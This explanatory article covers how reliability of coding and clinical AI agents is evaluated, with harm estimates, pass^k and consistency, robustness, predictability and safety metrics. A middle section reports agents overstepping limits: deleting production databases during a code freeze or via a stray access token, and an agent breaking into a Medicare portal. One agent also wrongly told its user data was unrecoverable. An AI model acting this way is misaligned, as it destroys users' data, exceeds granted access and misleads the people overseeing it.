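# Reliability of AI agents in coding and medicine: how it is measured and how much evaluation a deployment warrants

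## Agents, evaluations and high-stakes deployments

An AI agent is a language model that takes a series of actions through tools, such as editing files, running commands or writing to a medical record. Software companies now let agents change the code behind live products, and hospitals have begun to let them draft the records that doctors and nurses work from. One wrong action can do more harm than many correct ones do good, so anyone deploying an agent needs to know roughly how reliable it is. Reliability means how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely an agent performs, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average. Deployers usually estimate it by giving the agent test cases and grading what it does, which is called evaluation. Good test cases take money and expert time to make, so deployers must decide how much evaluation a particular deployment warrants.

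### What separates an agent from a chatbot

A chatbot returns text, so a wrong answer does no damage until somebody acts on it. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, contrasts chatbots with newer products that write and run code, manage files and carry out jobs across several applications. Anthropic says the practical difference is that an agent works in a loop, planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting until it has finished or needs to check with a person.

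The model in an agent produces only text. Software called the scaffold turns that text into actions and gives the model its tools, instructions and limits. To repair a bug, for example, the model might write a request to search the code for a certain function. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then writes a request to open a file, and so on, sometimes for hundreds of steps.

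The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which the Singapore government agency IMDA wrote for organisations deploying agents, distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions that the agent's tools and permissions allow. Autonomy is how far the agent works out its own steps instead of following a detailed procedure or waiting for approval. An important part of the action-space is whether the agent can write to a system or only read from it. An agent that misreads a patient's chart gives one person a bad answer, but if it writes the mistake into the chart, the mistake stays there for every nurse, pharmacist and specialist who later opens the record.

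An agent's performance depends on both its model and its scaffold, so a test result applies to that combination. Anthropic found that scaffold design had a substantial impact on long coding jobs. The model can matter just as much. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested seven versions of Hyperscribe, an agent that turns the audio of a medical visit into entries in the patient's chart. Three rounds of changes to its prompts and output formats left the median score at 83 or 84%. The next version used newer models, and the median rose to about 95%. Several of the team work for Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, but the comparison between versions is still informative, and it supports treating an agent as new for testing purposes when its model changes.

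Medical research often fails to distinguish clearly between models and agents. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) classified systems by what they did, regardless of what their makers called them. A model that only interprets a scan and writes a report did not qualify for the review, but a system that also called a separate tool to outline the lesion, fetched the patient's record and combined the results could qualify. Many clinical studies test models that only give advice, so their results apply only partly to agents, whose tool use remains untested.

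### One evaluation from start to finish

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sketches a test built around a security flaw that lets people log in with the password field empty. The test case, called a task, consists of a starting state (a copy of the code with the flaw still in it), an instruction telling the agent to fix the flaw, and a way of grading the result.

A run is one complete attempt at the task (Anthropic uses the word "trial"). During the run, the agent reads the login code, edits it, runs some tests of its own and stops. The testing software keeps a transcript of every step. It should restore the starting state before the next run, because otherwise the agent might find its earlier repair still in the code.

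A grader decides whether a run succeeded, and the login example has several. Two unit tests, short programs that each check one behaviour, try to log in with an empty password and with a missing one, and the system must refuse both. Standard analysis tools scan the new code for errors and security weaknesses. Another check looks in the security log for a record of the blocked attempt. A second language model reads the code and scores its quality against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria. The team running the evaluation can require every grader to pass, or combine the results into a weighted score and set a threshold.

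Most of these graders check the state of the system after the run and ignore the agent's report of what it did. For example, even if an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

A test suite is a set of tasks with their graders, and a benchmark is a test suite that many groups share to compare systems. The score most people quote is the share of runs across the whole suite that succeeded.

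A clinical evaluation has the same parts, but the grader is harder to build. For Hyperscribe, the starting state was the transcript of a visit and the patient's medical history, and each run produced one note. No unit test can decide whether a note is good, so for each case Shah and colleagues had a clinician read the transcript, compare three to five candidate notes, pick the best and the worst, and write a rubric. A second clinician then did the same independently. The suite had 823 cases, and each version of the agent wrote ten notes per case.

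### Why the same agent succeeds and then fails

Ten notes per case are useful because an agent can produce different outputs from the same input. A conventional program would need only one run, since its output would be the same each time. An agent's output varies mainly because its language model picks each word at random, favoring the more probable ones. Operators can reduce the randomness, but small differences in the order in which the hardware does its arithmetic can still change a word. One different word early in a run can lead the agent to run a different search, open a different file and make a different repair. The agent's environment can also change between runs, for example when a website loads slowly or a software library is updated.

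Longer tasks make this worse, because later steps build on earlier ones. If each of 50 steps has a 99% chance of success and any error ruins the run, the whole run succeeds only about 61% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 95% of the time. Real agents notice and fix some of their own errors, so this calculation underestimates how often they succeed, but it shows how an agent that rarely errs on a single step can be unreliable over a long task.

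A scaffold can compensate for some of the variation by retrying after an error. In the Hyperscribe experiments, 6.6% of attempts to generate a note hit at least one error, typically because the model's output was in the wrong format. With retries, 99.6% of attempts finished. But a finished note can still contain serious mistakes. One clinician praised a note as nearly perfect except that it recorded the psychiatric history of the patient's father as the patient's own. Retrying doesn't fix such an error because the software doesn't detect it.

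An average score doesn't show whether an agent's failures are concentrated in particular tasks. Two agents could each run a suite of 50 tasks five times and succeed in 210 of the 250 runs, or 84%. One might fail the same eight tasks every time and no others, so its owners could avoid giving it that kind of work. The other might have about a one-in-six chance of failing any task, in which case restricting the tasks it gets wouldn't help. Telling such agents apart requires repeat runs and measures of reliability beyond the average.

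### What makes a deployment high-stakes

How much an agent's reliability matters depends on how severe a failure would be, whether anyone can undo it, how many actions the agent takes, and whether a person checks each one. IMDA names similar risk factors, including the scope of an agent's actions, their reversibility and the agent's autonomy. The number of actions is a separate factor because the expected number of failures grows in proportion to it. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 actions, a team whose agent takes 100 actions a year will probably never see one, while a team whose agent takes 200,000 will see about 20 a year.

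A "severe failure" here means one whose harm is large or permanent, such as deleted production data or a missed medical emergency. Whether harm can be reversed also depends on someone noticing the failure in time. Engineers can restore an earlier version of the code in minutes, but only once they know the current version is broken.

Most agent actions are low-stakes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on a sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions by agents built on the company's models. Claude classified the calls, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, while 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The figures come from one provider in late 2025 and early 2026, and some of the actions may have been simulations. Even so, 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 actions. The sample also included agents deploying patches to live web applications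 and retrieving patients' medical records, two kinds of action that Claude rated as riskier than most.

IMDA's scale of human oversight runs from a person approving every action to the agent working alone, with people possibly auditing it afterwards. In between, the agent stops for approval at significant steps, or only at critical ones such as deleting a database. People tend to check less where checking would be most useful. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest jobs and 67% on highly complex ones, where approving each step becomes impractical. People also rely less on manual approval as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it work without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while the most experienced did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, which suggests that many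 were still watching.

### Two example deployments

Two invented deployments, with invented round numbers, will serve as running examples.

The first is a coding agent at a software company. Like nearly all modern software, the company's products use hundreds of libraries written by other people, known as dependencies. Their maintainers keep releasing new versions, often to fix security flaws. The agent watches for these releases, switches the company's code to the new version, rewrites any code the change breaks and runs the company's tests. If the tests pass, it merges the update, which goes straight into production without anyone reading it.

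The other works in a medical group with 50 clinicians. It listens to each visit and drafts a note, along with any orders needed, such as prescriptions, blood tests or referrals. The drafts are stored in the patient's record, and nothing takes effect until the clinician signs. Hyperscribe is a closely similar real system. It transcribes the visit, extracts a list of instructions from the transcript and converts them into chart commands from a fixed set.

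| | Dependency-update agent | Clinical drafting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Severe failure | An outage, corrupted customer data, or a malicious library running in production | A wrong dose, an overlooked allergy, or an emergency that the draft leaves out |
| Undoing it | Engineers can restore old code quickly, but not data that has leaked or that bad code has overwritten without a backup | The clinician can correct a draft, but cannot take back a drug the patient has swallowed |
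| Actions per year | About 5,000 merged updates | About 200,000 notes, some with several orders |
| Human check | None before the merge | A clinician signs every note and order |

The clinical agent may well be the safer of the two because clinicians sign its drafts, but how much safer depends on how closely they read them. At these volumes, each clinician signs about twenty drafts per working day, and after months of good drafts the temptation to skim is strong. IMDA considers this habit, known as automation bias, a growing concern as agents improve. It advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take to respond. Omissions are a particular worry because a missing sentence is harder to spot than a wrong one.

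### How far such agents are in use

Agents are now common in software development. On GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, more than 40% of the pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) opened in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. Rojas (2026) reports these figures in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, using the annual data GitHub published in October. GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so the true share is probably higher.

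Those figures cover who wrote the first draft, but not how many changes went live unread. A survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe gives some indication. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote, and only 14% said they had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the results call for some caution. Even so, letting an agent merge dependency updates by itself goes only slightly beyond what many teams already report doing.

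Agent-written code changes sometimes need fixing after they are merged. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 agent-written changes that popular open-source projects had accepted, and compared them with 5,044 human-written changes from the same projects and period. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes as for the human ones. The same agent supplied the fix in about 70% of cases.

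Medicine is further behind, and the headline figures for its use of AI cover more than agents. Garewal (2026), in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*, cites an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians use AI of any kind, including tools that never access a medical record. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly a third of US hospitals have built generative AI into their record systems.

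Products that act on records are nevertheless reaching the market. In September 2026, Oracle Health launched an agent for hospital nurses that enters bedside observations into the chart, according to Pennic (2026) in *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation*. A month later Epic, another maker of medical-record software, began letting its own agents and those its customers build work in other companies' applications, as Landi (2026) describes in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*. Epic is still only exploring agents for routine visits, according to Diaz (2026) in *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*. Some customers are adopting AI features more slowly than vendors release them. Memorial Health in Savannah, Georgia, has held back 50 of Epic's AI features and plans to introduce them gradually under clinical oversight,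 Diaz (2026) reports in *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features*.

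## How an agent's errors become harm

Memorial Health is right to hold back AI features if their errors would do more harm than going without them. Many errors do no harm, because someone spots them in time or because nothing depended on them. A deployer can forecast the harm from a whole deployment by multiplying four quantities:

Expected yearly harm = N × p × (1 − d) × s

N is the number of actions the agent takes in a year, and p is the share that contain an error. People or software catch a share d of those errors in time. The average harm of an error that gets through is s, in dollars, injuries, hours of downtime or whatever else the deployer wants to count. The idea of combining the probability of a failure with its severity comes from safety engineering. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines the risk from an agent as the probability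 that it breaks a rule times the expected severity of the breach, a definition it takes from a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick.

### Fifty thousand clinical notes

Suppose an agent drafts 50,000 notes a year, a quarter of the output of the clinical drafting agent in the running example. If 2% contain a serious error, that is 1,000 notes, and if the signing clinicians catch 80% of them, 200 get through. These rates are illustrative, but they show how strongly the number of missed errors depends on the reviewers.

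| Situation | Serious errors a year | Share caught | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000 | 80% | 200 |
| No human review | 1,000 | 0% | 1,000 |
| Clinicians start to skim | 1,000 | 60% | 400 |
| Better model, same reviewing | 500 | 80% | 100 |
| Better model, clinicians skim | 500 | 60% | 200 |

Without review, five times as many errors reach patients' records. In the last row, a better model halves the error rate, but clinicians come to trust it and catch only 60% of the remaining errors. That leaves 200 uncaught errors, the same number as before the model improved.

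Software can also catch errors, so d can be above zero even when nobody reads the output. If 1% of the dependency-update agent's 5,000 yearly merges break something, and automatic monitoring reverses 70% of those before customers notice, 15 bad merges a year still cause trouble.

The average harm per uncaught error, s, can mislead because a few errors can cause most of the harm. If one in 100 uncaught note errors injures a patient, at a cost of $200,000, and each of the others takes $100 of staff time to correct, s is about $2,100. The 200 uncaught errors a year then cost about $420,000, of which $400,000 comes from injuries to two patients. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time but otherwise does catastrophic harm could still have a good average.

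On these figures, review is well worth its cost. At two minutes per note and $150 an hour for a clinician's time, it costs $250,000 a year. Without it, 800 more errors would get through and do about $1.7 million of harm. But if the agent made serious errors in fewer than about 0.3% of notes, review would cost more than it saved. A clinic that doesn't know whether its agent's error rate is 2% or 0.2% can't tell whether review is worth paying for.

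That is the main reason to measure before release. The clinic knows N from its appointment records and can roughly estimate s from past complaints and claims, but it can't look up the error rate of a new agent. Somebody has to count errors, either on test cases or on real patients. In the starting case, about four serious errors a week get past the clinicians, so a clinic that took three months to notice a problem would have let through about 50.

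### Four incidents, and whether tests could have caught them

The argument assumes that tests can find the failures that happen in practice. Four well-documented incidents give a partial check.

In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a production database belonging to a user, Jason Lemkin, after he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told him the data could not be restored, but he recovered it himself. In a post on 20 July, reproduced by LatestLY, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". He said the company had begun automatically separating customers' development and production databases.

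A test before release could plausibly have caught this failure. The task is easy to build. It needs a copy of a live database, an instruction to leave it alone, and a grader that checks whether the data is still there afterwards. The agent might well have passed a single run, so Replit would have needed many. Replit could also have found the underlying weakness without running the agent, by checking whether an agent doing development work could reach production data.

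A similar deletion followed nine months later. On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, wiped the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single command to its hosting provider, Railway. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports the founder's account that the deletion took nine seconds. Abdelwahab explains the cause in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's own blog. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and decided that deleting a storage volume was a reasonable step. On the user's machine it found an access token, a kind of password for software, that gave access to everything in the account. It sent the command through an old interface that carried out deletions immediately, whereas a person deleting the same volume on Railway's website would have had 48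 hours to undo it.

At first, the newest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old, according to gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026). Railway later restored all the data from copies it keeps elsewhere and now applies the 48-hour delay to every deletion.

When PocketOS's founder complained publicly about the deletion, Railway's chief executive replied, "We have evals for this." Railway does continuously test its own agent, which uses a fixed set of tools, but those tests reveal little about another company's agent using a stray token and an old interface. To find the problem, someone would have had to run Cursor on a realistic copy of a developer's machine, including the token. That is a lot to ask of a small company, and narrowing the token's permissions would have been much easier.

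Amazon and the press disagree about the third incident. The Decoder, summarising a Financial Times report, describes a 13-hour interruption to a customer-facing Amazon system in December 2025, after engineers let the company's Kiro agent make changes and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon says the disruption was extremely limited and affected one service. It blames misconfigured access controls, which it says can cause trouble with any developer tool, and denies the newspaper's report of a second outage. Both explanations of the December interruption could be true, since the agent could have chosen a deletion that the misconfigured controls allowed. Rehearsing the job on a copy of the system might have shown that the agent would choose deletion, but finding the misconfigured controls would have required checking the real system's settings. Amazon has since made peer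 review mandatory for production access, which in effect raises d.

The fourth incident happened before release, when an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, the agent turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. It also read parts of internal program files and wrote a small test file to the server, but OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. The agent lacked the safeguards typical of the company's public models.

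The break-in happened "during internal training and evaluation", according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), so more testing of the same kind would have created more chances for it to happen. A test on a sealed network, with an imitation portal containing data the agent had no permission to read, might have revealed the behaviour safely. Evaluating agents can do harm if the test environment is connected to the live internet, and the evaluation budget should include the cost of preventing that harm.

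These cases can't show how often agents fail, because there is no count of comparable runs that went well. They are also the kind of failure that makes news. None involved a clinical agent, and newspapers would rarely report a wrong dose in one patient's note. The cases do suggest checking permissions first, because in all three deletions the agent had more access than it should have had, and this check takes far less time than building a test suite. Backups mattered as much as the agents' behaviour. Lemkin and PocketOS both got their data back, so what could have been a disaster was limited to a few days of disruption.

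### How much a human check catches

Researchers at Princeton set out the usual argument for human review in a submission to the US standards agency NIST, *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). If a person approves an agent's output before it takes effect, moderate reliability may be enough. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone. For unsupervised work where failure could be catastrophic, the researchers suggest a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999%, and in March 2026 they judged that no agent came close. At 5,000 updates a year, those rates would mean between five failures a year and one every twenty years. At 200,000 notes a year, they would mean between 200 failures a year and two.

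How far reviewers can make up for a less reliable agent depends on the catch rate, d. The 80% in the clinical example is an assumption, and deployers should not use it as their own estimate. The evidence from code is indirect. In Barnett's comparison of changes that open-source projects had accepted, the agents' changes were more likely than the human ones to need a later fix, so any checks the projects made did not remove the difference. But the catch rate can't be calculated from this study because it leaves out the faulty changes that reviewers rejected. In the survey that Kerner reported, nearly half of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code the same agents wrote. Such a review is probably less useful than one by a second person, because an agent that misunderstood the requirement when writing the code may misunderstand it again when checking.

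In the Hyperscribe experiments, a clinician spotted a misplaced psychiatric history in a clinical note. This shows that reviewers catch some serious errors, but not how many they miss. Clinicians have one advantage over most code reviewers, which is that they were at the visit and can compare the draft with what they remember. That advantage shrinks if they sign a whole day's drafts in the evening.

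Catch rates probably also differ by type of error. If clinicians caught 90% of wrong statements but only half of omissions, and the 1,000 errors were split evenly between the two, 300 would get through instead of 200. The extra errors would all be omissions, including the missed emergencies that matter most.

A deployer can measure d for its own reviewers by planting known errors in a sample of drafts and counting how many they correct, with a safeguard that removes any they miss before the note takes effect. This is more informative than tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent, because a low overrule rate could mean that the drafts are good or that nobody is reading them. Planting errors takes effort, though, and small samples give imprecise estimates. If reviewers found 80 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate could reasonably lie between about 71% and 87%. For the clinic,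 that range means roughly 130 to 290 uncaught errors a year.

People also have to catch an error in time. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare break-in by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, following a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, but nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports two further incidents that the company rated "critical" and did not discover or disclose until months later. Nobody can review a deletion while it is happening if it takes only nine seconds, so someone must approve actions that fast beforehand or be able to undo them afterwards. Railway's 48-hour delay gives people time to catch the error, though it doesn't make the agent any less error-prone.

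### The costs of waiting

Testing delays the use of a tool that might help people, and human work also contains errors. Suppose that clinicians writing their own notes leave a serious error in 1% of them. In 50,000 notes a year, that makes 500 serious errors, compared with 200 for the agent and its reviewers together. Each month of delay then means 25 more serious errors in patients' records, and clinicians lose any time the agent would have saved them.

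In software, delay can leave a known security hole open to attackers while the dependency-update agent's owners finish testing. Haste can also cause harm. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that IT teams are scrambling to patch security flaws that AI has uncovered, and that some of the patches have caused outages.

Another objection is that some failures appear only in use, however long the testing lasts. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes the bug behind a Microsoft outage in November 2026. Microsoft had shipped the bug in July, in a fix for the servers in front of its office software, and it did no damage for over three months, until a particular type of load made the servers lock up. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, and Woodruff's point is that people had written, reviewed and tested the software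 in the established way. Agents encounter at least as much variety as servers do, including conditions that a test suite is unlikely to cover, such as a forgotten token on one developer's laptop.

The results of a long test can also be out of date by the time it ends. Providers update their models often, and the Princeton researchers found that newer models are not always more reliable. After six months of testing, a hospital might have a precise error rate for a model that the provider has already replaced.

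These arguments don't justify releasing an agent untested, though they are good reasons not to test everything for as long as possible. Delay leads to 25 extra errors a month only if the agent makes serious errors in 2% of notes and clinicians catch 80% of them. If the agent's error rate were 10% and clinicians still caught 80%, 1,000 errors a year would get through, twice as many as when clinicians wrote the notes themselves. Suppose a month of testing would show the clinic whether its agent's error rate is 2% or 10%, and that without the test it would take three months to notice a bad agent. Testing would then lead to 25 extra errors if the agent is good and prevent 125 if it is bad, so it is worth the wait if the chance of a bad agent is more than about one in six.

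The amount of testing should therefore depend on what is at stake. Other industries already work this way. According to the Princeton submission, the international standard for industrial safety systems, IEC 61508, sets stricter failure targets and requires more rigorous development where a dangerous failure would do more harm. If a clinician reads every note an agent drafts, a short test followed by release to a few clinicians may be enough, provided the clinic also checks how well they read the notes. The dependency-update agent merges changes without review, so its owners have more reason to test it at length before the first unattended merge, or to have an engineer approve each update until they know how often the agent fails.

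## Measuring reliability beyond the average success rate

An agent's average success rate is enough to forecast how many failures a deployment will have, but not whether the agent will fail on the same tasks every time.

Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of runs. The steady agent always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, while the erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Either one would get about 1,000 of the 5,000 yearly dependency updates in the running example wrong. Restricting which updates the agent gets would reduce the failure rate only for the steady agent. The erratic agent's owners could instead rerun it after each failure, provided they could detect failures. Two retries would raise its success rate above 99% but would not help the steady agent, which would fail the same updates again.

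### At least one success, or all of them

Two measures, pass@k and pass^k, distinguish these agents. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass@3 | 80% | 99% |
| pass^3 | 80% | 51% |
| pass@8 | 80% | Over 99.99% |
| pass^8 | 80% | 17% |

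Pass@k suits work where a reliable check can pick out a good attempt, such as a mathematical proof that a computer can verify, while pass^k suits work where every attempt takes effect. The dependency-update agent falls between the two because the company's tests reject only some bad updates. Pass^k describes the clinical agent better because each patient visit normally produces one note. It gives the chance that the agent handles k similar visits without a mistake.

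*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of customer-service work, introduced the measure pass^k. The agent talks to a customer played by a language model, looks things up in an airline's or a shop's database, and has to follow the company's written policy. The grader compares the database at the end of the conversation with the state it should be in. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded in about 61% of single runs on the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was under 25%.

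Raising the average success rate to the power k gives the wrong answer, because it would put both agents' pass^8 at 17%. Testers have to work task by task. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs at a task, the estimates are:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the tester averages the results over all tasks. For example, if four of five runs succeed, four of the ten possible sets of three runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. Cubing the observed 80% success rate would give 51%, and with so few runs, cubing overestimates pass^3 on average.

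Real agents lie between steady and erratic. *E-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-step jobs in realistic software products and gives no credit for partly correct results. Its best model, Kimi-K3, averaged 74% over three runs per task. It solved 59% of tasks in all three runs (pass^3) and 88% in at least one (pass@3), so its results varied on 29% of tasks, and it never solved the remaining 12%. With the same average, a perfectly steady agent would have scored 74% on both measures, and a perfectly erratic one 40% on pass^3 and 98% on pass@3. The owner of an agent like Kimi-K3 would need to keep it away from some tasks and retry others.

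Some researchers divide pass^k by the average success rate to get a measure of steadiness that depends less on skill. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts customer-service tests to Southeast Asian languages, calculates this ratio with three runs. The steady agent scores 1, the erratic agent scores 0.64, and Kimi-K3's results on E-Bench give a ratio of about 0.80.

### Four dimensions of reliability

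Repeating a task under identical conditions reveals only one kind of unreliability. An agent might also fail when a website is slow, give no warning when a task is beyond its ability, or make a few mistakes that are far worse than the rest. Rabanser and colleagues drew four dimensions of reliability from how industries such as aviation and nuclear power define it: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They measure these with twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

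Consistency means behaving the same way when nothing has changed. Its main metric, outcome consistency, starts from the share of runs at a task that succeed, p. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives

Outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

and the overall score is the average over tasks. The steady agent scores 1 and the erratic agent 0.36. An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, so the metric means little without the success rate beside it.

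With few runs, the formula tends to score inconsistent agents too high. If a task's true success rate is 80%, five runs have about a one-in-three chance of all succeeding, which gives the task a perfect score. The task's true consistency is 0.36, but five runs give 0.49 on average. A task with a 50% success rate should score 0 but averages 0.2. The average error is (1 − true consistency) / K for K runs, so a tester can remove it by computing (K × measured score − 1) / (K − 1). Comparisons between agents remain fair if all of them had the same number of runs, although with five runs the differences look a fifth smaller than they are.

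The bias is a side effect of fixing a worse problem. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's live results page, the original formula gave zero to any task with mixed results, so succeeding four times in five scored the same as succeeding half the time. After four readers reported the mistake, the team chose a formula that describes the observed runs without estimating what further runs would show. Outcome-consistency figures from before the correction still circulate, including the 30% to 75% that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave in *New Paper*, an essay on the first draft. These figures aren't comparable with the current ones.

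Three other consistency metrics compare how the agent worked across runs. One measures whether it used the same kinds of action in the same proportions, another whether it took them in the same order, and the last how much its costs and running time varied. An auditor would care about the order of actions even when every run succeeded, because an agent that sometimes tests before it edits and sometimes afterwards is harder to check.

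Robustness means coping when conditions change. Each of its metrics is a ratio:

Robustness = success rate under changed conditions / normal success rate

The researchers measure an agent's robustness to faults by dividing its success rate when its tools malfunction by its normal success rate, and they cap the result at 1. If the success rate falls from 80% to 72%, the agent's robustness to faults is 0.9. For the other two metrics, they repeat the calculation after rewording the instructions and after changing the format of the agent's tools and data, for example by writing 2:00 PM for 14:00.

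Predictability is how well anyone can tell in advance which runs will fail. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Calibration measures how closely stated confidence matches results, so an agent should succeed in 80% of the runs where it states 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that states 80% confidence on every run and succeeds in 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is only 0.5, so a clinic couldn't use its confidence to decide which drafts need a careful second look.

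The predictability score itself is the Brier score, which combines the two:

Brier score = 1 − average of (confidence − result)²

Confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The agent that always claims 80% scores 0.84. If it always claimed 100%, it would score 0.80, the same as its success rate. An agent that always claims 100% therefore gets a better predictability score just by succeeding more often, which undercuts the researchers' description of their metrics as independent of accuracy.

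The researchers' measure of safety covers how often an agent breaks a rule and how severe the violation is. A second language model checks each transcript for violations, such as a refund of the wrong amount, and rates the worst one in each task as low (weighted 0.25), medium (0.5) or high severity (1).

Safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

A success rate counts all failures equally. Among the failures that the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found in an automated search of transcripts from τ-bench's airline tasks, one agent had refunded $200 for a delay instead of $100, and another had charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method of a customer whose budget was $1,000.

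Severity weights can't fully solve this problem either. An agent that does something disastrous in 1% of tasks gets a safety score of 0.99, and so does one that makes a trivial slip in 4%. The overall reliability score leaves safety out and averages the other three dimensions, because averaging safety in would hide rare disasters. On the tracker, every agent's safety score is higher than its overall score, so including safety would have made all 15 agents look more reliable. The researchers recommend treating any drop in safety as a reason to stop, whatever the other scores are.

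Neither running example resembles a customer-service desk, but the same four questions apply to both.

| | Dependency-update agent | Clinical drafting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeat one update from a fresh copy of the code | Draft several notes from one recording |
| Robustness | Make the download server time out, or reword the instruction | Have the record system list a patient's drugs in a new format |
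| Predictability | See if updates that later broke had lower stated confidence | See if low-confidence drafts contain more errors |
| Safety | Count changes outside the job, and rate the damage each could do | Count wrong doses and missed emergencies separately from typing errors |

### What tests of 15 models found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Every agent ran each task five times under identical conditions. Where possible, they also turned off the models' random choice of words, so the remaining variation came mostly from the hardware and servers.

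For the robustness tests, GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five ways, imitating the typos, abbreviations and half-sentences of real users. A separate test injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of tool calls. According to the pseudocode in the paper's appendix, the software retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. At those rates, only about 2% of all calls would have ended in an error that the agent had to handle.

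In late November 2026, Princeton's tracker still listed the same 15 models. The table gives their scores across both benchmarks and separates the six most accurate agents from the rest.

| | Six most accurate agents | Other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 67–80% | 17–62% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.69–0.87 | 0.55–0.80 |
| Same kinds of action | 0.79–0.90 | 0.77–0.88 |
| Same order of actions | 0.63–0.78 | 0.58–0.76 |
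| Robustness to faults | 0.95–1.00 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness to new formats | 0.94–1.00 | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.84–0.95 | 0.76–0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.80–0.93 | 0.36–0.77 |
| Discrimination | 0.54–0.75 | 0.54–0.71 |
| Tasks without a violation | 94–99% | 67–97% |

Calibration has improved most clearly. Early models often reported high confidence in wrong answers, while recent ones, Anthropic's in particular, estimate their overall success rate much more accurately. But they have hardly improved at discrimination, the ability to distinguish failed runs from successful ones. On GAIA, discrimination has stagnated, and in some of the newest models it has got worse. On τ-bench it has generally improved, but from such a low level that only two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, could raise their success rate even modestly by skipping the tasks on which they reported the lowest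 confidence. For now, a deployer who plans to send only low-confidence work to a human reviewer should test whether this catches more errors than picking work at random.

Recent models also break fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation, and severe violations are rare. But the study used 26 airline tasks, so it could easily miss a kind of failure that happens once in several hundred tasks.

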